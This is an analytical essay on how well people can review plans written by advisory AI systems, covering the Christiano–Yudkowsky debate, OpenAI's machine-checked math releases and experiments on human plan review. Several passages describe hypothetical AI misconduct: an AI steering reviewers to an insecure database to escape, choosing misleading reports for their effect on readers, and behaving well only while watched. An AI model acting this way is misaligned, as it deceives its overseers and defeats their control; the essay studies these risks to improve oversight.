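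One example is enough to prove that a short route exists or that a plan has a flaw, but to prove that a plan has no flaws, a reviewer has to cover every case. Christiano relied on the first point in his exchange with Wentworth. He accepted that finding a security hole in a program can be extremely hard, but said that confirming one is usually easy once someone points it out. He had looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. He therefore expects other AI systems to do much of the searching for flaws. A commenter objected that people could fix every flaw an AI points out and still not know whether any remained.

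Plans that involve other people are even harder to check. Another commenter said that checking whether some actions are the first half of a plan to take over the world is like analysing a game. The reviewer would have to consider how people might respond, what the AI could do next, how people might respond to that, and so on.

The kinds of output that people might ask for differ a great deal in how much they can check before anyone acts:

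| Output | What people can check beforehand | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal proof | Every step, by computer | Whether the formal statement means what people think it means |
| Tested code | Its behaviour on the inputs they try | Its behaviour on all other inputs |
| Laboratory protocol | The known hazards of each step | What the product does outside the laboratory |
| Social or strategic plan | How similar plans went in the past | How people will react to this one |

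### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics should be the best case for human review, and a recent release tested this on a large scale. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. The model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that OpenAI had supplied Lean versions of about 42% of the main results. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version might contain errors.

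OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. One contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the sign error, while Infobae credits outside experts. The 17 affected manuscripts are about 2% of the release, but this is not an error rate, because one day was far too short for anyone to examine most of the rest.

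Later assessments were mixed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), another mathematician said a senior colleague had tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

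These readers were experts who already knew the problems, in a subject where every step is supposed to be on the page, yet they could not quickly tell which manuscripts were right. An earlier warning came in February, when OpenAI ran a model on the ten research problems of a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Experts began to question some credible-looking solutions to the challenge almost immediately, and Scientific American expected proper vetting to take them days.

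Christiano's rule also compares making something with checking it as if the same kind of worker did both. With a plan-only AI, a machine makes the plan and a person checks it. OpenAI said that an average result in the October release took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A human expert may need days to check such a result, and mathematicians often spend months or years on a major one. So even if any one mathematician would find checking far easier than making, reviewers can fall behind a machine that produces results faster than they can read them.

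A computer checker can keep up much better. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, so checking was the easier job for the machine. Human mathematicians were still trying to follow the proof in the autumn, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

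### What a machine-checked proof leaves open

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper does not match its Lean code. They first used a small example to show how this can happen. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot an invalid proof of this true statement, based on the wrong factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot instead returned a valid proof using the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw Lean accept this proof might easily conclude that the original argument was sound.

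In the Navier–Stokes work, one of the mismatches concerns an estimate that bounds the size of a solution using the size of an input function *F*. To control *m* derivatives of the solution, the two versions need different amounts of information about *F*:

- written paper: *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*
- Lean code: *m* + 5 derivatives of *F*

The Lean version is weaker than the paper's result because it needs more information to reach the same kind of bound. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they say that readers should not trust the paper's intermediate steps on the basis of the code. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

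This is a small problem for anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a larger one for human review, because the written paper is the part that people read. The paper corresponds to the report that comes with a plan, and a machine can certify the plan without certifying the report. For example, a province might receive canal software with a valid proof that it never overfills a reservoir, but with a readable explanation of how it works that describes a different program.

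Someone also has to check that the formal statement is the one people care about. This is manageable for a famous theorem because mathematicians have agreed for decades on what the problem is. But for most plans, nobody has formally defined what counts as success, let alone what counts as harmless.

### Below the level of proof

Code without a proof is harder to check because testing covers only the inputs that someone tries. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Testing is still useful because most bugs affect many inputs. But a deliberate back door can respond to a single secret input, which ordinary testing has almost no chance of finding. HTML, the code that web pages are made of, poses a similar problem because harmful HTML is hard to recognise. Many websites therefore don't let users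 enter raw HTML and instead accept a simpler format in which users can't express anything dangerous.

A laboratory protocol also depends on the physical world. A biologist can check the doses and the known hazards of each ingredient, but cannot tell from a DNA sequence everything the resulting molecule will do. The biologist may have to make the molecule to find out. That test is also the first step of carrying out the plan, so it is only as safe as the laboratory's containment.

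Social and strategic plans are the hardest to check. Reviewers can't run a country twice to compare two policies, and past cases may mislead if the plan is new. People also respond to a plan once they hear about it. An engineer can confirm that the province's dam would hold, but not that the neighbouring country will accept losing its water.

This order is unfortunate for the plan-only proposal, because many of its most ambitious uses involve social and strategic plans. It also matters to the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Christiano's examples come largely from research and development, where people can often run something and see the result, while Yudkowsky's pivotal acts would take place only once, outside controlled conditions.

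### Accepting only answers that meet a specification

One proposal on LessWrong tries to avoid human judgment almost entirely. The user writes a test that a computer can apply to any answer, and accepts only answers that pass. But a great many answers may pass, and a hostile AI could pick the one that suits it best. So the user adds a restriction unrelated to quality, tight enough that only one or two passing answers remain. For example, the user might scramble the text of each answer into a number and require that number to end in certain digits. The AI can then do little except choose between the remaining answers or refuse to answer.

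The proposal's author expected subtle back doors to be very rare among all the valid ways to write a program, so a random restriction would probably exclude them. Let *q* be the share of passing answers that are harmful, and *m* the number of answers left after the restriction. If the restriction is effectively random, then

chance that the AI still has a harmful answer to choose = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

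If two answers remain and one passing answer in a million is harmful, the chance that at least one of the two is harmful is about two in a million. If half of the passing answers are harmful, that chance is 75%.

The writer Gwern Branwen objected that the harmful share could be high. There are far more ways for a system to be insecure than secure, so an ordinary answer may well contain an unintended security flaw. He imagined asking an AI for a plan to cure cancer that requires a database. Two popular databases would both work, but one has a history of insecure default settings. An AI trying to escape could recommend that one every time. It could justify the choice truthfully, because the database is flexible and widely used, and the reviewers would approve it.

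The author replied that the AI in this story has more freedom than the method allows. It decides which detail of the plan to influence, and it picks the one that matters most. Under the proposal, it would only choose between two complete plans it was given. The author also thought people could block this escape by keeping the AI off the internet and running the plan on a different computer. Gwern answered that people had already connected language models to the internet.

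The author's reply works well against a rare and carefully hidden back door. It does not address harm that is common among the passing answers, as the author conceded. The method is meant only for goals that a large share of acceptable answers would achieve without letting the AI out. If Bensinger's claim about ambitious plans is true, the most ambitious goals do not meet this condition.

The test can also be very hard to write. One participant in the debate over verification imagined hiring a contractor to write part of an app. Formal tools could in principle confirm that the code does what the customer wants, but describing what the customer wants in a formal language may take as much work as writing the code. If the test for the water plan measured only the flow to each town, it would pass a plan that dries up the wells across the border.

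### Do small, reversible steps help?

If people carry out a plan in small steps and can stop partway, reviewers need less of the foresight that Yudkowsky says they lack. The province could build one canal and run the software on it for a season. If the data on the local rock were wrong, engineers might see the leaks before anyone built the dam.

Christiano expects much of the useful work to have this form. He thinks early AI systems will complete impressive projects by combining smaller tasks that each get quick feedback, in large collaborations that at first include many people. He also rejects the idea that safety depends on one pivotal act. He thinks AI could reduce the danger through many ordinary contributions, such as better safety research and convincing demonstrations of the risk. If he is right, reviewers may rarely face a plan of the kind Yudkowsky describes.

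But the warning may come too late. If a plan has ten monthly stages and the damage from each appears within a month, people can stop after one or two. If the damage takes a year to appear, they will have finished all ten before they see anything wrong. People introduced chlorofluorocarbons gradually, for example, and could have stopped at any time, but for decades nobody saw a reason to.

Other harms depend on a threshold or a combination. Each new well may lower the water table slightly, until one more lets seawater into the supply. Several laboratories might each make a harmless component of something dangerous, and each reviewer would correctly approve their own part. Some steps can't be made small. Once a laboratory has released an organism that reproduces, it can't expand the trial gradually or call it off. A step may also take away people's ability to stop, for example if the province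 hands control of its whole water supply to software that nobody else knows how to run.

Christiano and Yudkowsky agree more about these irreversible steps than their exchange suggests. Christiano accepts that people have to align AI correctly on the first critical try. But he thinks they can learn useful things from earlier failures, and he expects developers to train AI systems continuously as the systems improve, with no sudden jump into unfamiliar conditions. Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only once a system is capable enough to be dangerous. He adds that a system aware of its situation can choose how it behaves while people are watching. If he is right, a season of good results from one canal would be weak evidence about what the same software will do when it controls the whole river.

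## How well do people judge AI-written plans in practice?

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about human review mainly from examples. More recently, several groups of researchers have tested how well it works by asking people to judge AI-written plans or ideas and then finding out which ones worked. The researchers could check the reviewers' answers because these were ordinary tasks that competent people could do themselves.

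### Six errands

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes the experiment that comes closest to a plan-only AI. The assistant, built on an older OpenAI language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote numbered plans for six everyday errands and then carried them out in a simulation. The researchers chose the errands so that three plans contained faults and three were correct. The 248 participants came from an online platform for paid studies, and each worked through all six errands.

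About half of the participants could edit each plan before the assistant began. Separately, about half could approve, correct or override each action as the assistant worked. Every participant reported whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

The results for the 127 people who could not edit the plans are the easiest to interpret, because they all judged the same six plans. The table combines the study's figures for this group. Its last column covers only the 63 who left everything to the assistant.

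| Errand | Plan | Readers who trusted the plan | Correct results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange currency | Faulty | 84% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Faulty | 84% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Faulty | 94% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 86% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, these readers distrusted about 13% of the faulty plans and about 13% of the correct ones, so their trust did not indicate whether a plan was sound. In the earlier formula for the odds of harm, *c* and *f* would be equal and the multiplier would be 1.

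That comparison is a little unfair to the readers. He and colleagues counted a plan as deserving trust only if it earned the top score on their five-point scale, but they asked participants about the outcome. The credit card plan fell short of the top score and still worked 78% of the time, so trusting it was reasonable. The trip plan was correct but nearly always failed, because the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that clashed with the request. Still, the readers don't do much better when judged by results. They trusted the currency plan, which never worked, about as often as the flight plan, which almost always worked.

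The currency plan had a small fault. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars, and the plan put both transactions into one step. The software could perform only one action per step, so it always missed one. The tutorial covered the format of the plans, but the step would look fine to anyone who read it as ordinary English. A reviewer had to know how the assistant would carry out the plan to catch the fault.

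Seeing the result helped these readers judge the currency task. Only 16% had distrusted the plan, but 46% distrusted the outcome. More than half still accepted the result, even though a transaction was missing.

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits raised the average score of the currency plan from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4, and the edited plan produced the right result in 10% to 13% of cases. But the edits also made the correct plans worse. In one group, the average score of the alarm plan fell from 5.0 to 4.3. Across all six errands, average quality fell slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. This is roughly what we should expect from people who can't tell which plans need changing, since edits can lower but not raise the score of a plan that already has the top score.

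Stepping in during execution helped more with the trip to Japan. Participants could see when the assistant chose the wrong itinerary and correct the choice. Among those who had not edited the plan, this raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%. The improvement fits Christiano's preference for small steps with quick feedback, although more than three-quarters of those results were still wrong.

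He and colleagues suspect that the plans misled people by looking plausible. Each had a clear structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant found planning difficult and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." The explanation is believable, but the experiment doesn't establish it because the researchers did not compare these plans with clumsier-looking ones.

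The stakes were also very low. The money was simulated, and participants earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. People would probably check a plan to pay their own credit card bill more carefully. The study can't show how much more carefully, because the three errands people had rated as riskier were also the three with faulty plans.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

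Experts judging work in their own field might do better. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, using ideas for research on language models. A research idea is a short plan for a set of experiments, and carrying it out shows whether it works.

The same team had earlier collected ideas from human researchers and from an AI system built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model. Expert reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea preferred the AI's. For the new study, the team recruited 43 researchers and gave each one an idea drawn at random from their preferred topics. The AI had written 24 of these ideas and people had written the other 19.

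The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea and wrote a four-page paper about the results. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the central method. Then 58 experts reviewed the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. The scores run from 1 to 10.

| | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
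| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended up slightly ahead, but when Si and colleagues treated each idea as one data point, the final differences could have been due to chance. So the study is good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI's ideas relative to the human ones, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

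This is partly because the first reviewers had to guess how the experiments would turn out. Some said their ratings assumed success. The second panel could see the results and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

The AI also proposed some things that sounded impressive but were hard to do. Six of its ideas required people, such as native speakers of several languages, to judge the model's output, and one reviewer had praised such an analysis as a possible major contribution. The researchers who carried out these ideas used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed this change. Another AI idea relied on a dataset that did not exist. The gap remained when the team left out the six ideas that required human judges, so impractical proposals of that kind explain only a small part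 of it.

The early ratings of individual ideas also predicted their later scores very little. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of scores rose together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they had no linear relationship. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.17 among the AI's ideas and 0.02 among the human ones. For excitement, it was −0.32 among the AI's ideas, so those rated more exciting at first tended to score lower later, although a correlation of that size can easily arise by chance with only 24 ideas. Carrying out only the AI ideas with the best early ratings would have worked little better than choosing among them at random.

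Reviewers may be somewhat better at predicting which ideas will work than these correlations indicate. The two rounds used different panels, and differences in taste would weaken the correlation even if the first panel had some insight. All the ideas were also about new ways of prompting language models, where it may be unusually hard to tell in advance what will work.

### Choosing between two ideas

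Predicting which of two ideas will work better should be easier than scoring each one. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 experts pairs of competing methods from published papers, with the results removed, and asked which method had done better on a set of standard tests. Five experts judged each of the 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each.

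The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as guessing. Using only the best expert on each topic raised this to 60%, but the researchers identified the best experts by their scores on the same questions, so that figure overstates their accuracy.

Each expert agreed with the majority of their panel about 75% of the time. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a shared professional opinion. Voting can cancel out individual mistakes only if the voters know something about the answer, and these experts apparently knew very little, so a larger panel would probably not have helped.

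The researchers also gave GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, further training on 6,000 earlier pairs with known results and a tool for finding related papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right, or 64.4%. Wen and colleagues describe this as beating the experts by a large margin, but a difference of seven pairs could be luck. The system's 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs is more convincing, though the experts did not attempt all of those. Leading models without the extra training did no better than guessing, even with the same search tool.

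Both methods in every pair the experts compared came from published papers, so most of the hopeless ideas had probably already dropped out. That made the comparisons hard. A safety reviewer mainly has to spot terrible methods, and someone who can't rank two respectable ones may still be able to do that.

A newer paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), reports that smaller models with this kind of training match or beat leading general-purpose models at forecasting which ideas will succeed. So the skill seems to come largely from studying many past outcomes. A reviewer could consult such a model, but it would have far fewer relevant outcomes to learn from if the plan were unlike anything people have tried.

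### When the queue doubles

People who review plans at work have to find time to read them, while participants in an experiment read them because a researcher has asked them to. Software companies provide the best data on whether reviewers find the time, because they keep detailed records of a similar kind of review. A programmer who wants to change a program submits the change as a "pull request", and a colleague usually reads it before anyone merges it into the main code.

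*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

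The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by automating reviews.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

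These percentages understate the change, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests the company handled in early 2025, it was handling about 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have been reading less carefully, since we might otherwise expect them to comment on more pull requests as the total rose. But some silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, because a good change may need no comment.

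AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. The records show no sign that reviewers had stopped caring about AI-written code. He and colleagues conclude that human attention had become the bottleneck.

The company's merge rate is the closest measure of approval in these records. It fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers call essentially flat, but the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have become stricter, or developers may have abandoned more of their own attempts because the AI made attempts easier. A high merge rate doesn't show that reviewers are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 95% of changes if 95% were good.

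### Why steady revert rates don't show that review still works

If weaker review lets more bad code through, developers should later have to undo, or "revert", more of it. At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say it can't rule out some loss of quality.

The trouble is that developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem:

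revert rate = share of changes with a serious defect × share of those defects that someone finds and reverts

If 2% of changes have a serious defect and developers find and revert half of those changes, the revert rate is 1%. If the defect rate doubles to 4% but developers catch only a quarter of the defective changes, the revert rate is still 1%. This is plausible when fewer people read the code, because fewer will know it well enough to notice a defect.

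Developers can also repair a defect without reverting the change that caused it. At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug fixes per developer were 2.6 times their earlier level, and new features per developer were 2.1 times theirs. The researchers had no records from the company's issue tracker, so they could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old defects or for new AI-written ones.

In the 7 and 14 days after one of their AI-written changes merged, developers were no more likely to submit a fix in the same part of the code than a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but two weeks is a short time for a defect to surface, and a security hole that nobody has found yet would not show up in any of these numbers.

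All of this evidence comes from one company that was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending for it, so other companies may have kept more of their human review. People can also usually undo a bad change to software, which makes light review less risky there than for the dam in the earlier example, which the province couldn't undo.

### The cost of waiting

Tallinn predicted in 2011 that competition would push people to shorten the time their machines spent waiting for a human. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues more broadly that AIs that only advise, with people approving and executing every action, will be less intelligent, efficient and economically valuable than agents. He reasons that all problems are fundamentally reinforcement-learning problems, which roughly means that a system solves them best by acting and learning from the results. If he is right,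 people who insist on approving every action will get worse answers as well as slower ones.

Human review slows a task by a larger factor as the AI gets faster. Suppose a task has 30 steps, each of which takes an AI one minute to do and a person five minutes to approve. The task takes 180 minutes with review and 30 without it, so review makes it take six times as long. If a new model does each step in six seconds, the task takes 153 minutes with review and 3 without it, so review makes it take 51 times as long, even though the reviewer works at the same speed.

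The software company's experience partly fits this argument. The share of changes that people reviewed fell, and late in the study the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, which reduced the wait. But people were still reviewing about two-thirds of all changes in April 2026. Some users may not mind less human review. One participant in the *Plan-Then-Execute* study complained that the plans were far too detailed, and doubted that people need to see everything an AI will do "as long as the job gets done".

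*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that AI companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. The book was written to oppose building superhuman AI, so the page is not a neutral source, but its explanation fits Gwern's argument.

The argument about speed is much weaker for a single large plan. If a dam takes five years to build, a three-month review adds 5% to the time, and a mistake would do far more harm than the delay. Waiting is the biggest problem when an AI makes thousands of small decisions that each seem too minor to review. But carrying out a large plan can require many such decisions, as when canal software has to decide every hour which gates to open.

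### From ordinary plans to superhuman ones

Poor results on ordinary tasks are some evidence that people would also do poorly on harder ones. If most readers can't see that an assistant will skip a transaction when it carries out a short plan for exchanging currency, they are unlikely to notice a mistake that depends on unfamiliar physics. Good results would have been weaker evidence that people can judge harder plans, because none of the tasks tested required facts or reasoning that people don't have.

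But the studies mostly measured how people judge plans when they have little time and little reason to try hard. Nine minutes is not long to judge a research method, and a government would want a much longer review before approving a dam. Engineers with several months and a budget for tests would surely do better than the people in these experiments. The studies didn't measure how much better, or test the slow, adversarial review that people would presumably want for a dangerous plan.

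The evidence on trials is more encouraging. Readers of the currency plan became much more suspicious once they saw the result, and experts found flaws in research ideas after someone had tested them. Where people can safely try part of a plan, they should probably rely on the trial more than on anyone's opinion of the written plan.

Better AI may also make careless review harder to notice. Half of the six errand plans were faulty, so a reader who trusted all of them would have been wrong half the time. If 99% of an AI's plans were sound, the same reader would be wrong only 1% of the time, and would have little reason to check more carefully and very little practice at finding faults.

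All three experiments depended on someone knowing the right answer. He and colleagues wrote out the correct sequence of actions for each errand, Si and colleagues paid people to carry out the ideas, and Wen and colleagues took the answers from published results. No researcher could write out the correct answer in advance for a superhuman plan. The nearest substitute is to give people plans that are too hard for them to judge but that better-informed experts can mark. Some researchers use this method to test whether other AI systems can help a reviewer.

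The faults in these experiments were also unintentional, because nobody had trained the models to get bad plans past a reviewer. The researchers asked people whether a plan or idea would work, not whether it would hurt anyone. A reviewer who correctly predicted that the province's canals would deliver water could still have missed the harm to wells across the border.

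## Does the review depend on the AI's model of what people care about?

The plans in those experiments were short enough to read in full. For a plan as large as the dam and its canals, the reviewer depends on a report that leaves out nearly all the consequences. If it leaves out a harmful one, even a careful reviewer will miss it. An AI can choose well what to include only if it has a good value model, which is an internal picture of what people care about, and it could have an excellent one but still not act on it.

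### Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky

Karnofsky's pseudocode leaves this choice to its last line, `report(best)`. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Yudkowsky counted that line among four "magical" parts of the proposal, meaning only that nobody had said how they would work. The AI would have to understand what the user wants, predict the results of actions, search for a good plan, and explain the plan to the user.

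A reviewer can compare only the plans that the AI's search finds. Karnofsky's program tries every possible action, but Google Maps doesn't check every route, and no real planner could check every plan. Yudkowsky used the Rubik's Cube as an example. Anyone can count the moves in a given solution, yet after thirty years of work researchers could only guarantee a solution of at most 20 moves, not the shortest one for each position. So a planner's answer depends both on how it scores plans and on which plans its search reaches. The runners-up that Karnofsky wanted displayed would come from the same search, so a much safer plan might never appear among them.

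Explaining the plan may be harder still. If IBM's chess program Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and the player asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. Yudkowsky also imagined an AI recommending a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. People could not work out for themselves that the protein would fold into the shape the AI claimed. This example is dated, because programs like AlphaFold can now predict many such shapes, and laboratories can measure them. But the protein's other effects in the body also matter to the patient, and the reviewer may have to rely on the AI to mention them.

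Yudkowsky objected to the obvious remedy, requiring reports that people can understand, with an example adapted from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that there is no way, that the patient will soon die, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient despairs and commits suicide. This gets rid of the disease at no cost, and the prediction comes true only because the patient read the report.

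The trouble in this example comes from choosing the report for its effect on the reader. Yudkowsky went through several effects that a designer might aim for:

| The AI picks the report that | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| leaves the reader with the most accurate predictions | A grim prediction comes true because someone reads it |
| leads to the best outcome, as the AI defines "best" | A false report may lead there more reliably than a true one |
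| leaves the reader happiest | The AI may persuade the reader to take drugs |

### What counts as an effect?

Karnofsky did not want the AI to choose its words for their effect. In a comment on Yudkowsky's reply, he sketched a safer version of AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no real computer could run exactly. The program would calculate the best policy, and a fixed routine with no goal would print it. Another fixed routine would answer questions of the form "What will be its effect on ___?" People would study the answers, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and only then carry out the policy by other means.

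Yudkowsky pointed out that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, so it has no clear place to look up a plan's effects on anything else. His more general objection was that people who ask about a plan's effects want to hear about the ones that matter to them, so the AI has to know which those are. Suppose a plan frees up a lot of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. If the AI doesn't know that people value music, it may report only the freed storage. Its makers could tell it to report every change to every file, but then it would also have to list changes to its own files, and the list would never end.

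Karnofsky answered that ordinary software has overcome such problems many times. Google Maps doesn't find routes the way a driver would, but its route map shows drivers what they need. Yudkowsky replied with the example of the program that won a contest to improve Netflix's film recommendations. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought people would find its recommendations much harder to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its builders had good tools for explaining them.

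Google Maps is a weaker precedent than Karnofsky thought. Its designers knew in advance that drivers care about time, distance and traffic, so they could build those concerns into the display by hand, in effect supplying the value model themselves. Designers can't do this for consequences that no one has thought of. Yudkowsky had run into the same difficulty with his own plans for people to monitor the most significant events inside an AI. He noted that they would need a program to identify those events.

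### Wentworth's fusion generator

In 2020, Wentworth described a version of the problem in which the AI is honest and not hostile. Someone asks a future language model to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that a person could build in a garage. The design works as described, the user shares it online, and soon the world has cheap, clean power. But the design can also easily be turned into a bomb, so anyone can now build a thermonuclear weapon in a garage. The user never thought to ask about this risk, and the AI would have confirmed it if asked but had no reason to raise the subject.

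The physics is far-fetched, and one commenter pointed out that a bomb-maker would need materials and a lot of electricity as well as a design. But the story still shows a gap in the usual advice to try a plan on a small scale first. The user tried the generator and it worked, but publishing the design was the irreversible step. Wentworth noted that limiting an AI to reversible actions doesn't help here, because nobody can take information back, and an AI that gives people no information is useless.

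Wentworth compared such an AI to a table saw, which is safe as long as its operator uses it safely. That is usually good enough for a saw, because anyone can see what the blade would do to a finger. But people want a powerful AI for problems they don't understand, where they also don't know the dangers. Some table saws stop automatically when the blade touches skin, and he wanted AI designers to build in a similar safeguard. He concluded that the more complex the problems an AI can handle, the more it needs its own model of what people want, and the more closely its solutions have to fit that model.

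A commenter described how a language model that imitates human writing could produce the same omission. Suppose that 99% of the people able to invent a garage fusion reactor would see the danger and keep quiet, while the other 1% would miss it and publish. Only the 1% would write a text that begins "To make a fusion reactor", so a model asked to continue that text will write what one of them would write, without mentioning the danger.

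### Do people learn to ask the right questions?

One critic thought Wentworth had shown only that nothing is perfectly safe, including knives. The usual argument for tool AI is that it would not be working against its users, and the bomb story does not address that argument. The critic also pointed out that accident rates have probably been falling for centuries as people learned to handle dangerous technology.

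Wentworth put his side in terms of dice. If designers solve a safety problem, they roll once. If they leave it to users, every use is another roll. Suppose each use carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disastrous oversight. Then

chance of at least one disaster in *n* uses = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*

which is about 63% after 1,000 uses. The critic hoped that the rolls would become rarer. If people learn enough to cut the risk by 1% after each use, the expected number of disasters over any number of uses is less than 0.001/0.01, or 0.1, so the chance of ever having one stays below 10%.

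Learning makes a big difference, but only if people notice their mistakes, survive them, and later face similar plans. A superhuman plan is likely to be unlike earlier ones, and each more capable AI could push the risk per use back up. Wentworth's alternative also has a weakness, because the designers take the risk only once, but if they fail, every user inherits the fault. The critic accepted that AI systems would eventually have to do most of the safety work, but thought this might not happen until well after advanced AI arrives, and that people could do part of it themselves until then.

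Another commenter called the story a case of misuse, because the AI did what its user wanted and the harm came from spreading a dangerous technology. This commenter's solution was to control who can use the AI. Wentworth agreed that restricting access was necessary but thought it was not enough, since a small group of well-meaning people could still forget to ask about bombs. Someone else suggested that a human inventor could have made the same mistake without any AI, and that training courses and teams paid to imagine harmful uses would help. Wentworth basically agreed, arguing that the ability to notice problems has to grow along with the ability to build things.

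Whatever we call it, the reviewer never saw the one fact that would have changed the decision, even though the AI could have supplied that fact.

Under another proposal, the AI would help only when it was confident that the user wanted something and understood the implications. In the fusion case, it would keep talking until the user had clearly understood and approved the consequences for society. The commenter who proposed this preferred it to an AI that infers people's values and acts on them, because such an AI might exploit errors in what it had learned, become overconfident, or manipulate people. Checking for understanding leaves the decision to the user, but the AI still needs a model of what people care about, because a dam has thousands of implications and the AI has to decide which ones the user must understand.

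### Three ways to fill a report

Reporting every predicted consequence could take months to review, though it looks like the most cautious option. If the AI predicted 100,000 separate consequences of the water plan, one reviewer spending 30 seconds on each would need about 833 hours, or 21 working weeks, to read them. Even then, the reviewer could miss a harm because of how it was worded. Yudkowsky warned against descriptions that lump together outcomes people value very differently. "Groundwater falls across the border" could mean that farmers have to lower their pumps slightly, or that a village has nothing to drink.

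A fixed list of questions is much shorter. The province could ask about the effect on drinking water, jobs, wildlife and neighbouring countries, and add a question about weapons after hearing Wentworth's story. Two hundred answers would take less than two hours to read. The AI does not have to guess what matters, because people decided that beforehand. The argument about learning is also most convincing here, since people can add a question after each new kind of accident and ask it about every later plan. But a list written from past accidents is least reliable for plans that work in new ways.

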